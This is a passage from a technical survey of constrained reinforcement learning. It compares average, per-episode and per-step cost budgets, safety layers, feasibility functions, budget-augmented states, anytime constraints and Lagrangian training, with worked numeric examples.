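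Eckel and colleagues observed this effect during the first third of training. Agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier had a lower average cost than agents trained with a barrier function, a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. But their episodes were much shorter, and their longest violations took up more of each episode (85% compared with 76%). Eckel and colleagues warn that agents might learn to end episodes early, which would keep the measured cost low. Their results, from three runs per method, show that low costs and short episodes occurred together, but do not establish that the agents fell because falling lowered the cost. Hoppers often fall early in training anyway. Evaluators can detect the problem by reporting episode length and cost per step alongside the total cost.

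Some methods end episodes early on purpose. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) replace the constrained problem with an ordinary one that stops when the agent gets into danger. They reason that people usually stop at once when they meet danger, and rarely learn how to behave safely once in it. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes methods that stop an episode once its cost passes the limit. As a result, some of the average costs it reports are exactly 25.00. Those averages reflect the simulator's cut-off, which a deployed robot lacks unless its engineers build one, and give little information about what the agent would have done if the episode had continued.

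### Episode length and discounting

A fixed total becomes stricter as episodes get longer. A budget of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of steps in an episode of 1,000 steps, but only 0.25% in an episode of 10,000. If engineers train a robot on short episodes and then deploy it for ten times as long, its total cost will be about ten times as high, even if its behaviour is unchanged.

Small risks also accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one passes 50% after 69 steps and reaches 99.996% after 1,000. The expected number of accidents over those 1,000 steps is 10, so a robot with a cost of 1 per accident would be well within a budget of 25. To keep the chance of any accident in the 1,000-step episode to 1%, the risk at each step must be about one in 100,000. Likewise, a 1% risk per episode makes an accident almost certain over 1,000 episodes.

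A total budget can control this risk if it is small enough. Wachi and colleagues use a standard inequality, which bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state by the expected number of steps spent in one. A budget of 0.01 therefore ensures that at most one episode in a hundred contains any violation. A budget of 25 doesn't limit how many episodes contain a violation, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

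Discounting makes late violations count for less. With cost discounted at 0.99 per step, a cost of 10 counts as 3.7 at step 100 and as 0.07 at step 500. If a designer applied the budget of 25 to discounted cost, a robot could avoid hazards for 138 steps and spend the remaining 862 inside one, for a discounted total just under 25. Violating on every step forever adds up to a discounted cost of 100, so the natural equivalent of violations on 2.5% of steps would be a discounted budget of 2.5. Even with that smaller budget, the robot could spend its last 630 steps in a hazard.

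The same effect can simplify planning. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes cutting off an infinite-horizon problem once the remaining discounted cost is below a chosen tolerance. With costs of at most 1 per step and a tolerance of 0.1, that happens after about 690 steps. Whether it is acceptable to ignore the rest depends on why the designer discounted cost. If a collision at step 900 does as much damage as one at step 10, discounting understates the harm of the later one.

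An example from Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, shows an agent exploiting this. The agent has to reach a target, and the only action that takes it there costs 1, while waiting costs nothing. If the agent takes the costly action with probability δ at each step, its expected discounted cost is

δ / (1 − β(1 − δ))

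where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.99, this is 1 if the agent acts at once and about 0.09 if δ is 0.001, although the agent eventually incurs the full cost either way. No policy is optimal, because the agent can always reduce its discounted cost by waiting longer. Savas and colleagues note that this behaviour comes from combining discounted cost with a requirement to reach the target that takes no account of time.

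In a CMDP with equal discount factors for reward and cost, delay has no such advantage, because waiting shrinks the reward by the same factor as the cost. Suppose an action at step t brings extra reward ΔR and extra cost ΔC. With discount factors γ_r for reward and γ_c for cost, the agent accepts the action when

ΔR / ΔC > λ · (γ_c / γ_r)^t

If the discount factors are equal, the right-hand side is λ at every step, so the exchange rate between reward and cost stays constant. If they differ, the agent shifts its spending earlier or later. Suppose λ is 2, reward is discounted by 0.99 per step, and cost is not discounted. By step 100 the agent requires about 5.5 units of reward per unit of cost, so it would skip even shortcut A and do most of its spending early. If only cost is discounted, at the same factor, the agent requires about 0.7 units by step 100 and would take shortcut D too.

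Different discount factors may be appropriate when the quantities being discounted change at different rates. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give the example of computing, where the price of components and the cost of processing power fall at unrelated rates. But using different factors complicates the optimal policy. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never randomises from a certain step onward. Before that step, the agent's choice may also depend on the step number, and randomisation adds at most as many extra actions in total as there are constraints. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for computing such a policy when there is one cost to minimise and another to constrain.

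### Enforcing a per-step limit

An engineer can check whether a policy meets an average budget by running it many times and averaging the cost. To guarantee a per-step limit, the agent must know what an action will lead to before taking it.

One method corrects each action just before the agent carries it out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a *safety layer* to the policy network. It relies on a measured quantity z, such as the temperature in a data centre, that has to stay at or below a limit C. A neural network learns how much z changes in one step for each unit of each control, a list of numbers g that depends on the state. If the policy proposes action a, the predicted next value is z + g·a. The layer then makes the smallest change to a that keeps this prediction within the limit:

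a* = a − g · max(0, (z + g·a − C) / (g·g))

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and the policy's action would turn the fans down by 2 units. If each unit adds 0.8 degrees, the temperature would reach 25.6. The layer reduces the change to 1.25 units, which brings the temperature to 25.

The formula assumes that at most one limit needs correcting at a time. It also needs a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the distance to a hazard. The usual benchmark cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the hazard's edge, so it gives no warning as the robot approaches. In Dalal and colleagues' simulations, agents with the safety layer never broke a limit while learning the task. That record excludes the network's earlier training on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended if the agent broke a limit. In a real system, the initial data would have to come from a safe source,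 such as existing logs.

Looking one step ahead is not enough if the agent can reach a state from which no action is safe. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop, so it will crash if it is 8 metres from a wall. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the *safe set*, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the *feasible set*, the states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. Before the crash, the car is in the safe set but not the feasible set. Dalal and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the limit slightly inside the true boundary, which leaves room for inertia, and by working on physical systems where an action's effects appear quickly.

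When violation is unavoidable, a per-step limit gives no guidance, because every action breaks it. *FAITH* (2026) therefore switches objectives outside the feasible set, where it minimises the worst harm still to come. The car still brakes, and hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second instead of 10.

A designer can remove such dead ends in advance. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) divides the aircraft's possible states into a finite number of cells and deletes every cell that has no safe action. Any action that leads to a deleted cell then counts as unsafe, which may leave other cells without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until there are no more cells to delete. Every remaining cell has at least one action that keeps the aircraft among the remaining cells. This guarantee is exact for the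 grid, but for the real aircraft it depends on how well one representative state describes the rest of its cell.

Grids become impractical when a state has many dimensions, so other methods learn a *feasibility function*. This is a function F of the state that is zero or less exactly when every state the policy can reach from there satisfies the limit. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, use

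F(x) = E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 1 if the agent is violating the limit now, about 0.37 if it is certain to do so for the first time in 100 steps at γ = 0.99, and 0 if it never will. The expected total of future cost also works as a feasibility function. Because costs are never negative, that total can be zero only if every later step costs nothing. A total budget of zero and a per-step limit of zero are therefore the same rule, and the two kinds of rule diverge only when some cost is acceptable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a feasibility function reduces the endless series of future limits to one condition per state, but that a continuous problem still has infinitely many states.

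A learned feasibility function needs data on violations to be accurate, and a safer agent produces less of that data. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the *safety paradox*. They prove, under some assumptions about the system, that in states far from a violation, the upper bound on the relative estimation error grows as the policy becomes safer, because the time to the first violation becomes more variable. They therefore train a second policy to seek out violations. When more than 95% of the visited states appear feasible, this policy collects half of the training data. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, their method had the fewest violations of those they compared, and its return was competitive with the best. The method suits simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage.

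The learned function's estimates are also positive almost everywhere, so Yang, Teh and colleagues treat any state with a value up to 0.1 as feasible. At γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a violation 230 steps later would pass this test. They justify the tolerance by assuming that an agent in an infeasible state will violate the limit within a bounded number of steps.

A compromise is to limit expected future cost in every state the agent can reach, instead of only at the start of the episode. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for driving. The rule excludes the robot that parks in a hazard in one episode out of forty, because its expected future cost after parking is far more than 25. It is also less restrictive than a ban on risky states. In the paper's example, two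 cars meet at a narrow corridor, where going in is always riskier than giving way. The limit lets the car enter if it can find a safe way through, which a ban would not allow.

During training, the method gives reward less weight in states where the expected future cost is high. It had 33% fewer collisions on a task with a simulated four-legged robot and moving obstacles, and at most half as many violations on a driving benchmark, without much loss of reward. But the training objective weights states by how often the policy visits them, so the method only approximates a rule that applies equally to rare states. The results support using the method to reduce violations, but they do not guarantee that it will prevent them.

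Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that no method can strictly guarantee a per-step limit in a random environment it has no model of, because the cost of a step may have no upper bound. They aim for a high probability instead. Their method tracks the highest cost so far in the episode and counts only increases in it, so step costs of 1, 3, 2 and 4 become increases of 1, 2, 0 and 1. These add up to 4, the episode's peak cost. The method then requires that

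mean of the peak cost + k × variance of the peak cost ≤ limit

A larger k gives a higher probability that an episode stays within the limit. This probability applies to the whole episode, so it does not shrink with each step as a per-step probability would. The drawback is that the approach is cautious. If the mean and variance are both 1, 99% assurance requires a k of about 10, so the policy qualifies only for limits of about 11 or more.

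Tracking the peak turns a per-step limit into a total budget. Wachi and colleagues show that the reverse is also possible, because a total stays within its budget in every episode exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point. The choice between the two rules therefore depends more on which quantity the designer wants to limit than on what an algorithm can express.

### Matching the rule to the hazard

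An average budget suits harms that are small, recoverable and additive, such as delays, lost data packets or wear on a machine. Two minor delays are about twice as bad as one, and it matters little which episode they fall in. The agent can accept cost where it brings the most reward, which is why the average budget of 8 gave the highest return of any rule that kept the shortcuts' average cost to 8. An average budget can also be used when some violations are unavoidable. It suits rare disasters only if it is very small, and engineers then need very many episodes to check that the policy meets it.

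Per-episode constraints suit resources that can run out. A battery holds a fixed amount of energy, so it can run flat on a given day even if its average consumption is low. Jeong and colleagues study base stations with a fixed energy allowance and block any action that would exceed it. This works because a base station can always switch itself off. An aircraft can't do that in flight, so an engineer would have to reserve enough budget for a safe landing.

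A per-step limit is the right choice when harm begins suddenly at a threshold, as with the temperature of a server, the torque on a joint or the distance to a pedestrian. Being far from one pedestrian does not make up for hitting another. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes such constraints as among the most common in real applications and among the most challenging. A per-step limit alone is a poor fit when harm builds up gradually, as with radiation or noise, because exposure just below the limit can continue indefinitely.

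Researchers disagree about whether a total budget or a per-step limit is easier to enforce. Wachi and colleagues consider per-step limits easier to handle, both in theory and in practice, and note that methods with a safety guarantee during training typically rely on them. Zhao, Li and colleagues consider per-step safety much harder. Much of the difference depends on what the agent knows at the start. An agent with a reliable model and a safe action in every state can check each step separately. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), earlier theoretical work on hard per-step limits in linear models assumed that the agent already knew some safe actions or a safe part of the environment. Without that knowledge, an agent has to discover the limits by breaking them, so a promise of no violations during training is not credible.

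Many systems have both kinds of hazard and need both kinds of rule. The hypersonic flight controller, for instance, has hard constraints, which end the episode as soon as the aircraft violates them, and soft constraints, which don't affect which states are feasible. Combining rules usually lowers the return. If the robot with the five shortcuts has an average budget of 8 and also a per-step limit of 4, it takes A and B every time and D in three episodes out of four, for a return of 22. The per-step limit excludes C, which lowers the return by 3. The limit is worth that loss if a single cost of 6 would destroy the robot, but not if it would only scratch the paint.

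## Giving the agent its remaining budget

An ordinary CMDP policy chooses actions based only on the current state. If the robot reaches the same spot in two episodes, once after no violations and once after fifty, the policy treats both cases identically. This does no harm under an average budget, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Under a limit on each episode, however, whether the robot can take the next shortcut without exceeding the limit depends on how many violations it has already committed.

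### Two shortcuts with random costs

Suppose the robot passes two shortcuts in every episode and has a budget of 8. The first gives a reward of 5 and costs either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The second gives a reward of 4 and always costs 4.

| Rule | Best policy | Return | Average cost | Costliest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 per episode | Take both | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| At most 8 in every episode, past cost unknown | Take only the first | 5 | 4 | 6 |
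| At most 8 in every episode, past cost known | Take the first, and the second if the first cost 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

With an average budget, the robot takes both shortcuts every time, whether the first cost 2 or 6. Half of its episodes cost 6 and half cost 10. If no episode may cost more than 8 and the robot can't see its past cost, it has to give up the second shortcut, because it can't tell when it has enough budget left. A robot that knows its past cost takes the second shortcut whenever the first cost 2, which recovers half of the lost return.

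### The budget as part of the state

The repair is to add the remaining budget to the state. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a problem whose discounted cost must stay under a limit with probability 1 can be rewritten as an ordinary decision problem and solved by standard methods. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the idea to neural-network policies. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".)

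Their agent observes one extra number, z, which is the fraction of its budget that remains. It starts each episode at z = 1, and after a step with cost c it has

z′ = z − c/d

With a budget of 25, each violation lowers z by 0.04. Twenty-five violations bring z to zero, and the next one makes it negative. From then on, the agent receives a fixed penalty −n at every step instead of its usual reward.

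The general version of the update also divides the right-hand side by the discount factor for cost. Sootla and colleagues set that factor to 1 in their experiments, so z could only fall. With a factor of 0.99, z would grow by about 1% on every step without cost, so a robot that stayed out of hazards for 100 steps would have 2.7 times its original budget.

Sootla and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the enlarged problem is an ordinary one whose optimal policy depends only on the state and z. If the penalty is infinite, any policy that avoids it keeps every episode within budget. A large finite penalty approximates this. Only the environment changes, so engineers can use any learning algorithm.

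Sootla and colleagues tried the change with three standard algorithms on a pendulum task with a budget of 30. They trained each algorithm five times and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes. None of the modified agents exceeded the budget in any test episode, whereas agents trained with an average constraint sometimes did. On a double pendulum, the average-constraint agents favoured the task when starting from some positions and safety when starting from others, so that low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones.

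Two further experiments separate the effects of the penalty and the extra state variable. Without the penalty, agents behaved much like unconstrained ones. On the double pendulum, agents that had the penalty but couldn't see z left much of their budget unused and did worse at the task, much like the robot that has to skip the second shortcut. Hiding z made little difference on the single pendulum, because all episodes began from nearly the same position, so the agents had spent about the same amount by any given step and didn't need z. Tracking the remaining budget matters when episodes reach the same state with very different past costs.

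The designer still has to choose n. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary rewards on that task were at most 1 in size. On a Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, and in a few others the agent gave up most of the task to stay safe. The method also does nothing to prevent overruns during training. Putting the budget in the state has also failed on tasks with dense hazards, as a later section describes.

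Because the remaining budget is an input, the operator can tighten the limit without retraining the agent. An agent trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with 40 or 80 as agents trained for those budgets. When Sootla and colleagues drew the training budget at random between 5 and 100, the resulting agent had fewer overruns at 40 and 80 than the one trained only at 60. Researchers call a problem a *budgeted MDP* when a single policy has to work for a range of budgets. Some language agents also read how much budget they have left, as a later section describes.

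An infinite penalty is too strict for a designer who only wants to limit average cost. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) also track past cost, but they penalize an episode only if its total cost exceeds the budget. The penalty is λ times that total. They prove that any sufficiently large λ yields a policy whose average cost is within budget.

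A simplified version of their example has a fast route with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a slow route with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and a budget of 4. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes both routes, so the agent switches to the slow one only when λ exceeds 2.5. Jiang and colleagues' penalty applies only to the fast route, so the agent switches when λ exceeds 1. If the budget of 4 applies to the average cost, the best policy is to take each route half the time, for a return of 5.5. Neither penalty produces this policy, because the agent jumps from always taking the fast route to never taking it, just as the robot with five shortcuts did around λ = 2.

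### Anytime constraints

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan and Zhu, gives the exact theory of budgets that the agent must stay within at every moment of every episode. If costs are never negative, this is the same as a per-episode constraint, because a running total that never falls can't end within the budget after exceeding it. The two differ when the agent can regain budget. Refuelling a car, for example, is a negative cost, but a route is useless if the car runs out of fuel before reaching the petrol station, even if it would have finished with a full tank.

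McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that ignore past costs can be arbitrarily far from optimal, even in problems with one state, two actions and two steps. The state, the step number and the total cost so far are enough for an optimal policy, so the agent doesn't need the full history.

The agent also doesn't need the coin toss that an average budget required at shortcut C. Under an anytime constraint, every action that a feasible policy might choose must itself be safe, so the agent can always choose the one with the highest expected return.

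To find the best policy, McMahan and Zhu list every combination of state and total cost that the agent could reach safely. They start from the initial state with a total of zero. At each combination, they keep only the actions whose highest possible cost would still fit in the budget, and add the combinations those actions can lead to. The result is an ordinary decision problem, which standard algorithms can solve. Some combinations may be dead ends with no permitted action, and an optimal policy for the new problem avoids them.

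The difficulty is the number of possible totals. In the benchmark tasks, each step costs 0 or 1, so a budget of 25 allows only 26 totals. If every step has its own cost with many decimal places, the number of totals can double with each step and reach 32,768 after 15 steps. For a single budget, McMahan and Zhu bound the number of totals by H · 2^(k+1), where H is the number of steps and k is the number of binary digits used to record each cost, so each extra digit doubles the bound.

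No method can avoid this growth in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With an average budget, choosing shortcuts was a fractional knapsack problem, which is easy because the robot can take a shortcut part of the time. With an anytime constraint, each shortcut either fits within the budget or doesn't, so the choice becomes an ordinary knapsack problem. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

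If the agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of some small unit, it has far fewer totals to consider. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal return and exceeds the budget by at most H times the unit. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps, while a version that could exceed the budget by up to 10% solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds.

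A designer who can't accept any overrun can apply the rounded method to a slightly smaller budget. But even a small cut to the budget can sharply reduce the best return, as it does with the five shortcuts when a per-episode budget drops from 11 to 10.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method that avoids this trade-off for a single budget. It tracks how much reward the agent still has to earn and finds the lowest-cost way to earn it. Rounding then causes errors in the reward but not in the cost, so the policy stays within budget and its return is as close to the optimum as the designer wants. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper also settles the equivalent question for deterministic policies with an average budget, which had been open for nearly 25 years.

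### Dividing the total into local allowances

An agent can also do without a penalty if it is given, in each state, a limit on the cost it may incur next. Early methods of this kind derived the limit from averages.

Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method from 2018 starts with a policy that is already within budget. Suppose that policy has an average cost of 15 over 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. The spare 10 units are spread over the episode, 0.01 for each step. Every state s then gets an allowance L(s), which is the old policy's expected further cost from s plus 0.01 for each remaining step. A new policy must satisfy

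E[c + L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

in every state, where s′ is the next state. Adding up these conditions from the start of the episode to the end shows that the new policy's expected cost is at most 15 + 10 = 25.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau's backward-value method from 2020 estimates the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it reaches a state, adds the expected further cost, and requires the sum to stay within the budget. The method uses the average past cost over episodes rather than the cost incurred in the current one. With the two random shortcuts, the average past cost at the second shortcut is 4 and taking it adds 4, so the rule allows it in every episode, including those that end with a cost of 10. Jiang and colleagues also object that local constraints of this type depend on cost estimates, so errors in the estimates make the agent too cautious or too reckless.

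Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, combine a local rule with a budget that changes during the episode. They first learn Q*(s, a), the lowest expected further cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. Reward plays no part in this step. With a remaining budget δ, the agent may then take only actions with

Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

and it chooses the most rewarding of those. This excludes actions that are cheap now but leave too little budget to finish. Take the earlier variant in which shortcut A costs 2 but leads into a corridor with four unavoidable steps of cost. A robot with 5 units left could pay the 2, but it needs 6 to get out, so the rule removes A.

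If nothing in the environment is random, subtracting each cost from δ makes this rule exactly equivalent to the total budget. With random outcomes, an unlucky step can leave the agent in a state where no action satisfies the rule. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update, which without discounting is

δ′ = V*(s′) + δ − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected further cost from the next state. The agent always receives enough for the safest way to continue, plus whatever it had to spare before the step.

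The two random shortcuts show the drawback of this approach. Before the first shortcut, the robot has 8 units and needs an expected 4, so it has 4 to spare. It still has 4 to spare afterwards, whether the shortcut cost 2 or 6. It then takes the second shortcut in every episode, and half the episodes cost 10. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore prove a guarantee about the average cost, although the agent tracks a number that looks like a remaining budget.

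The method's average cost was within budget on all 38 benchmark tasks tested, in which agents learn only from recorded data. It had the highest return of any method within budget on 16 of them. Individual results varied widely. On PointButton1, a navigation task, the average cost was 79% of the budget with a reported spread of ±210%, so some results must have been far over budget.

They also trained an agent on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. On congested routes, the human captains had such encounters at a rate of 30%. The agent reduced the rate to 26% and reached its destination 88% of the time. A competing method reduced it to 11% but never reached its destination.

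A simpler design divides what is left by the time that is left. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, sets the limit on the cost of step t at

τ_t = (remaining budget) / (T − t)

where T is the length of the episode. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) In dense or rapidly changing traffic, a further factor between 0 and 1 lowers the limit. If the policy proposes an action whose predicted cost is above τ_t, a filter replaces it with a safer one. No step can use more than the remaining budget, so the total stays within it as long as the predictions are right and a cheap enough alternative always exists.

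On four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. It did so without keeping the car further from others. On the merging task, for example, the smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 25.4 to 19.8. The baseline was the same driving policy without a filter, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from tracking the budget.

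The rule can also work badly when costs come in lumps. Suppose the robot passes the five shortcuts in order, one per step, with a per-episode budget of 8:

| Shortcut | Cost | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8/5 = 1.6 | blocked |
| B | 3 | 8/4 = 2 | blocked |
| C | 6 | 8/3 ≈ 2.7 | blocked |
| D | 4 | 8/2 = 4 | allowed |
| E | 5 | 4/1 = 4 | blocked |

The robot earns 4 by taking a shortcut with one of the worst ratios of reward to cost, when it could have earned 22 from A and C. Dividing the budget evenly suits small, steady costs such as fuel consumption or gradual wear.

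### Spending what is left near the end

Tracking the remaining budget stops an agent from offsetting a high-cost episode with a low-cost one. The agent can still use its full budget in every episode, and tracking can shift costs towards the end of the episode.

Under an average budget, an optimal agent requires the same reward λ* for each unit of cost in every state. Under a limit on each episode, the reward it requires is not fixed but depends on how much reward it would have to forgo later because the budget is gone. At the first of the two random shortcuts, a cost of 2 leaves enough budget for the second, so the robot loses nothing, while a cost of 6 makes it forgo a reward of 4. The expected loss is 2, so the robot takes the first shortcut for its reward of 5 but would decline it for a reward of 1.

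At the last step, spending budget forgoes no later reward, so its price is zero. Suppose the robot has spent 2 units on the first shortcut, has 6 left, and comes to shortcut E instead of the usual second one. E costs 5 and gives a reward of 1. With an average budget and λ* = 2, the robot would refuse E, because the same budget would earn more reward in other episodes. With a limit on each episode, it accepts, because unspent budget is worthless once the episode ends. Uncertainty strengthens this effect, because an agent that doesn't know what later steps will cost has a reason to keep a reserve, and loses that reason as the end approaches.

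Tomashevskiy's threshold has the same property in an extreme form when each violation costs 1. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025 and stays below 1 for the first 975 steps, so the filter blocks every violation. The limit reaches 1 when 25 units and 25 steps remain, and the robot may then violate the constraint on every remaining step.

Whether this matters depends on what the cost represents. If it is charge drawn from a battery that a technician recharges overnight, using the last of it is sensible. If it is harm to other people, the designer can subtract a small penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, even while the agent is within budget, so that the agent declines options like E that gain too little reward for the harm they cause. Separate budgets for shorter windows limit how much the agent can save up, although it may then use up what is left at the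 end of each window.

### Whether a plan stays optimal midway

In an ordinary decision problem, the best plan at the start remains the best at every later state the agent reaches. This is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, and most learning algorithms rely on it. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that it can fail under a limit on average cost.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) give the example in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. It starts by moving at random, with equal probability, either to a region where it gets no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a junction. At the junction, it chooses between a safer region with a reward of 10 per step and a riskier one with a reward of 20 per step, where it spends 10% of its time in bad states.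 Choosing the riskier region gives an overall average of (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%, which is over the limit, so the optimal plan is to choose the safer one. But an agent that started at the junction with the same limit would choose the riskier region, because 10% is less than 12.5%.

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at the junction if one adjusts the limit. The unlucky half of all runs contributes 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 points for the half that reaches the junction. Within those runs, that is a limit of 5%, and only the safer region meets it.

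They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, since the agent at the junction is still held back by misfortunes it now knows it has escaped. Their lottery example shows the opposite fault. A person wants to limit the average time spent broke to 30%, and would be broke 20% of the time by living carefully and not winning. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the person can plan to squander any winnings and be broke for life, and the average rises only to 20.8%. The constraint permits this recklessness because a win is so rare that it barely affects the average.

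Haviv proposes applying the limit to each run. That would stop the lottery winner, but it leaves no feasible policy in the junction example, because half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only the consequences of decisions, which here means leaving the unlucky region out of the limit. The agent then chooses the riskier region, whether it plans at the start or at the junction. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) instead uses a "uniform-feasibility" constraint and a recursive equation that holds for the whole problem and its sub-problems.

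Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, found a starker case. An agent can wait safely for as long as it likes or try to reach a goal. Each attempt has a 10% chance of ending the matter, and one in ten of those endings is a disaster. Any policy that keeps making attempts therefore ends in disaster 10% of the time. If the limit is 9%, a policy that depends only on the current state can never make an attempt, because even a small probability of trying at each step adds up to the same 10%. (The theorem that such policies are good enough requires every episode to end, and here the agent could wait forever.)

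The best plan is to choose randomly, once, at the start. With probability 0.9 the agent commits to trying until it either reaches the goal or has a disaster, and otherwise it waits forever. Overall, it reaches the goal 81% of the time and has a disaster 9% of the time. But once the agent has committed to trying, its risk of disaster is 10%, which would exceed the limit if the plan were assessed from that point.

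This matters for agents that replan as they go. If the agent in Haviv's example replans at the junction with a fresh limit of 12.5%, it chooses the riskier region and the overall average rises to 15%. An agent with a per-episode limit avoids this problem if its state includes the remaining budget and each new plan starts from that budget, not the original total. Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so Bellman's principle holds and the original plan is still the best one for whatever budget is left.

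## Training with a Lagrange multiplier

For a small problem, the linear program gives both the optimal policy and the optimal multiplier, λ*, which sets how heavily cost is weighted against reward. A designer who trains a neural network knows neither in advance, so most training programs look for both at once. After each batch of episodes, the program raises the multiplier λ if the agent's average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under. Meanwhile, the agent keeps improving its policy using the current λ. The method is popular in large part because it needs only small changes to an ordinary learning algorithm. Its main weakness is that cost can swing far above and below the budget during training.

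### The training loop

Each iteration of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost of the episodes that finished. This is the estimate of J_C.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)), where K is a small positive number, the step size.
4. Change the policy so that it favours actions with a high value of (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ), where A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages.

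With d = 25 and K = 0.05, an average cost of 35 raises λ by 0.5, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by the same amount. The update takes the maximum with zero because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost.

In the earlier example of a robot at a hazard, driving across had a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 3. With λ = 0.1, the combined advantage in step 4 is (0.5 − 0.3) / 1.1, or about 0.18, so training makes crossing more likely. With λ = 1, it is (0.5 − 3) / 2 = −1.25, so training makes crossing less likely.

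Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates to a reasonable size. At λ = 100, the combined advantage of crossing would be −299.5 without the division, large enough to wreck the policy in one update, but is about −3 with it. The division weights the cost advantage by u = λ / (1 + λ) and the reward advantage by 1 − u. The two count equally at λ = 1, and cost has three-quarters of the weight at λ = 3.

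This version of the loop comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel estimate future reward and future cost separately. Some earlier programs estimated a single combined total, reward minus λ times cost, an estimate that goes out of date as soon as λ changes. Stooke and colleagues also compare the budget with undiscounted episode costs, although their learning algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

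### Why cost overshoots the budget

A toy model with two numbers shows the problem. Suppose that when cost is free, the agent's learning raises its average cost J by 5 in each iteration, because it is finding faster routes through the hazards. Each unit of λ pushes the cost down by 5. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.05, the next values are

J′ = J + 5 − 5λ

λ′ = max(0, λ + 0.05(J − 25))

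where J can't fall below zero. Cost holds steady when λ is 1, so a perfect controller would bring J to 25 and λ to 1 and leave them there. Starting from J = 10 and λ = 0, the run goes as follows:

| Iteration | Average cost J | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 40 | 1.44 |
| 9 | 31.9 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 3.17 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.40 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | 0 |

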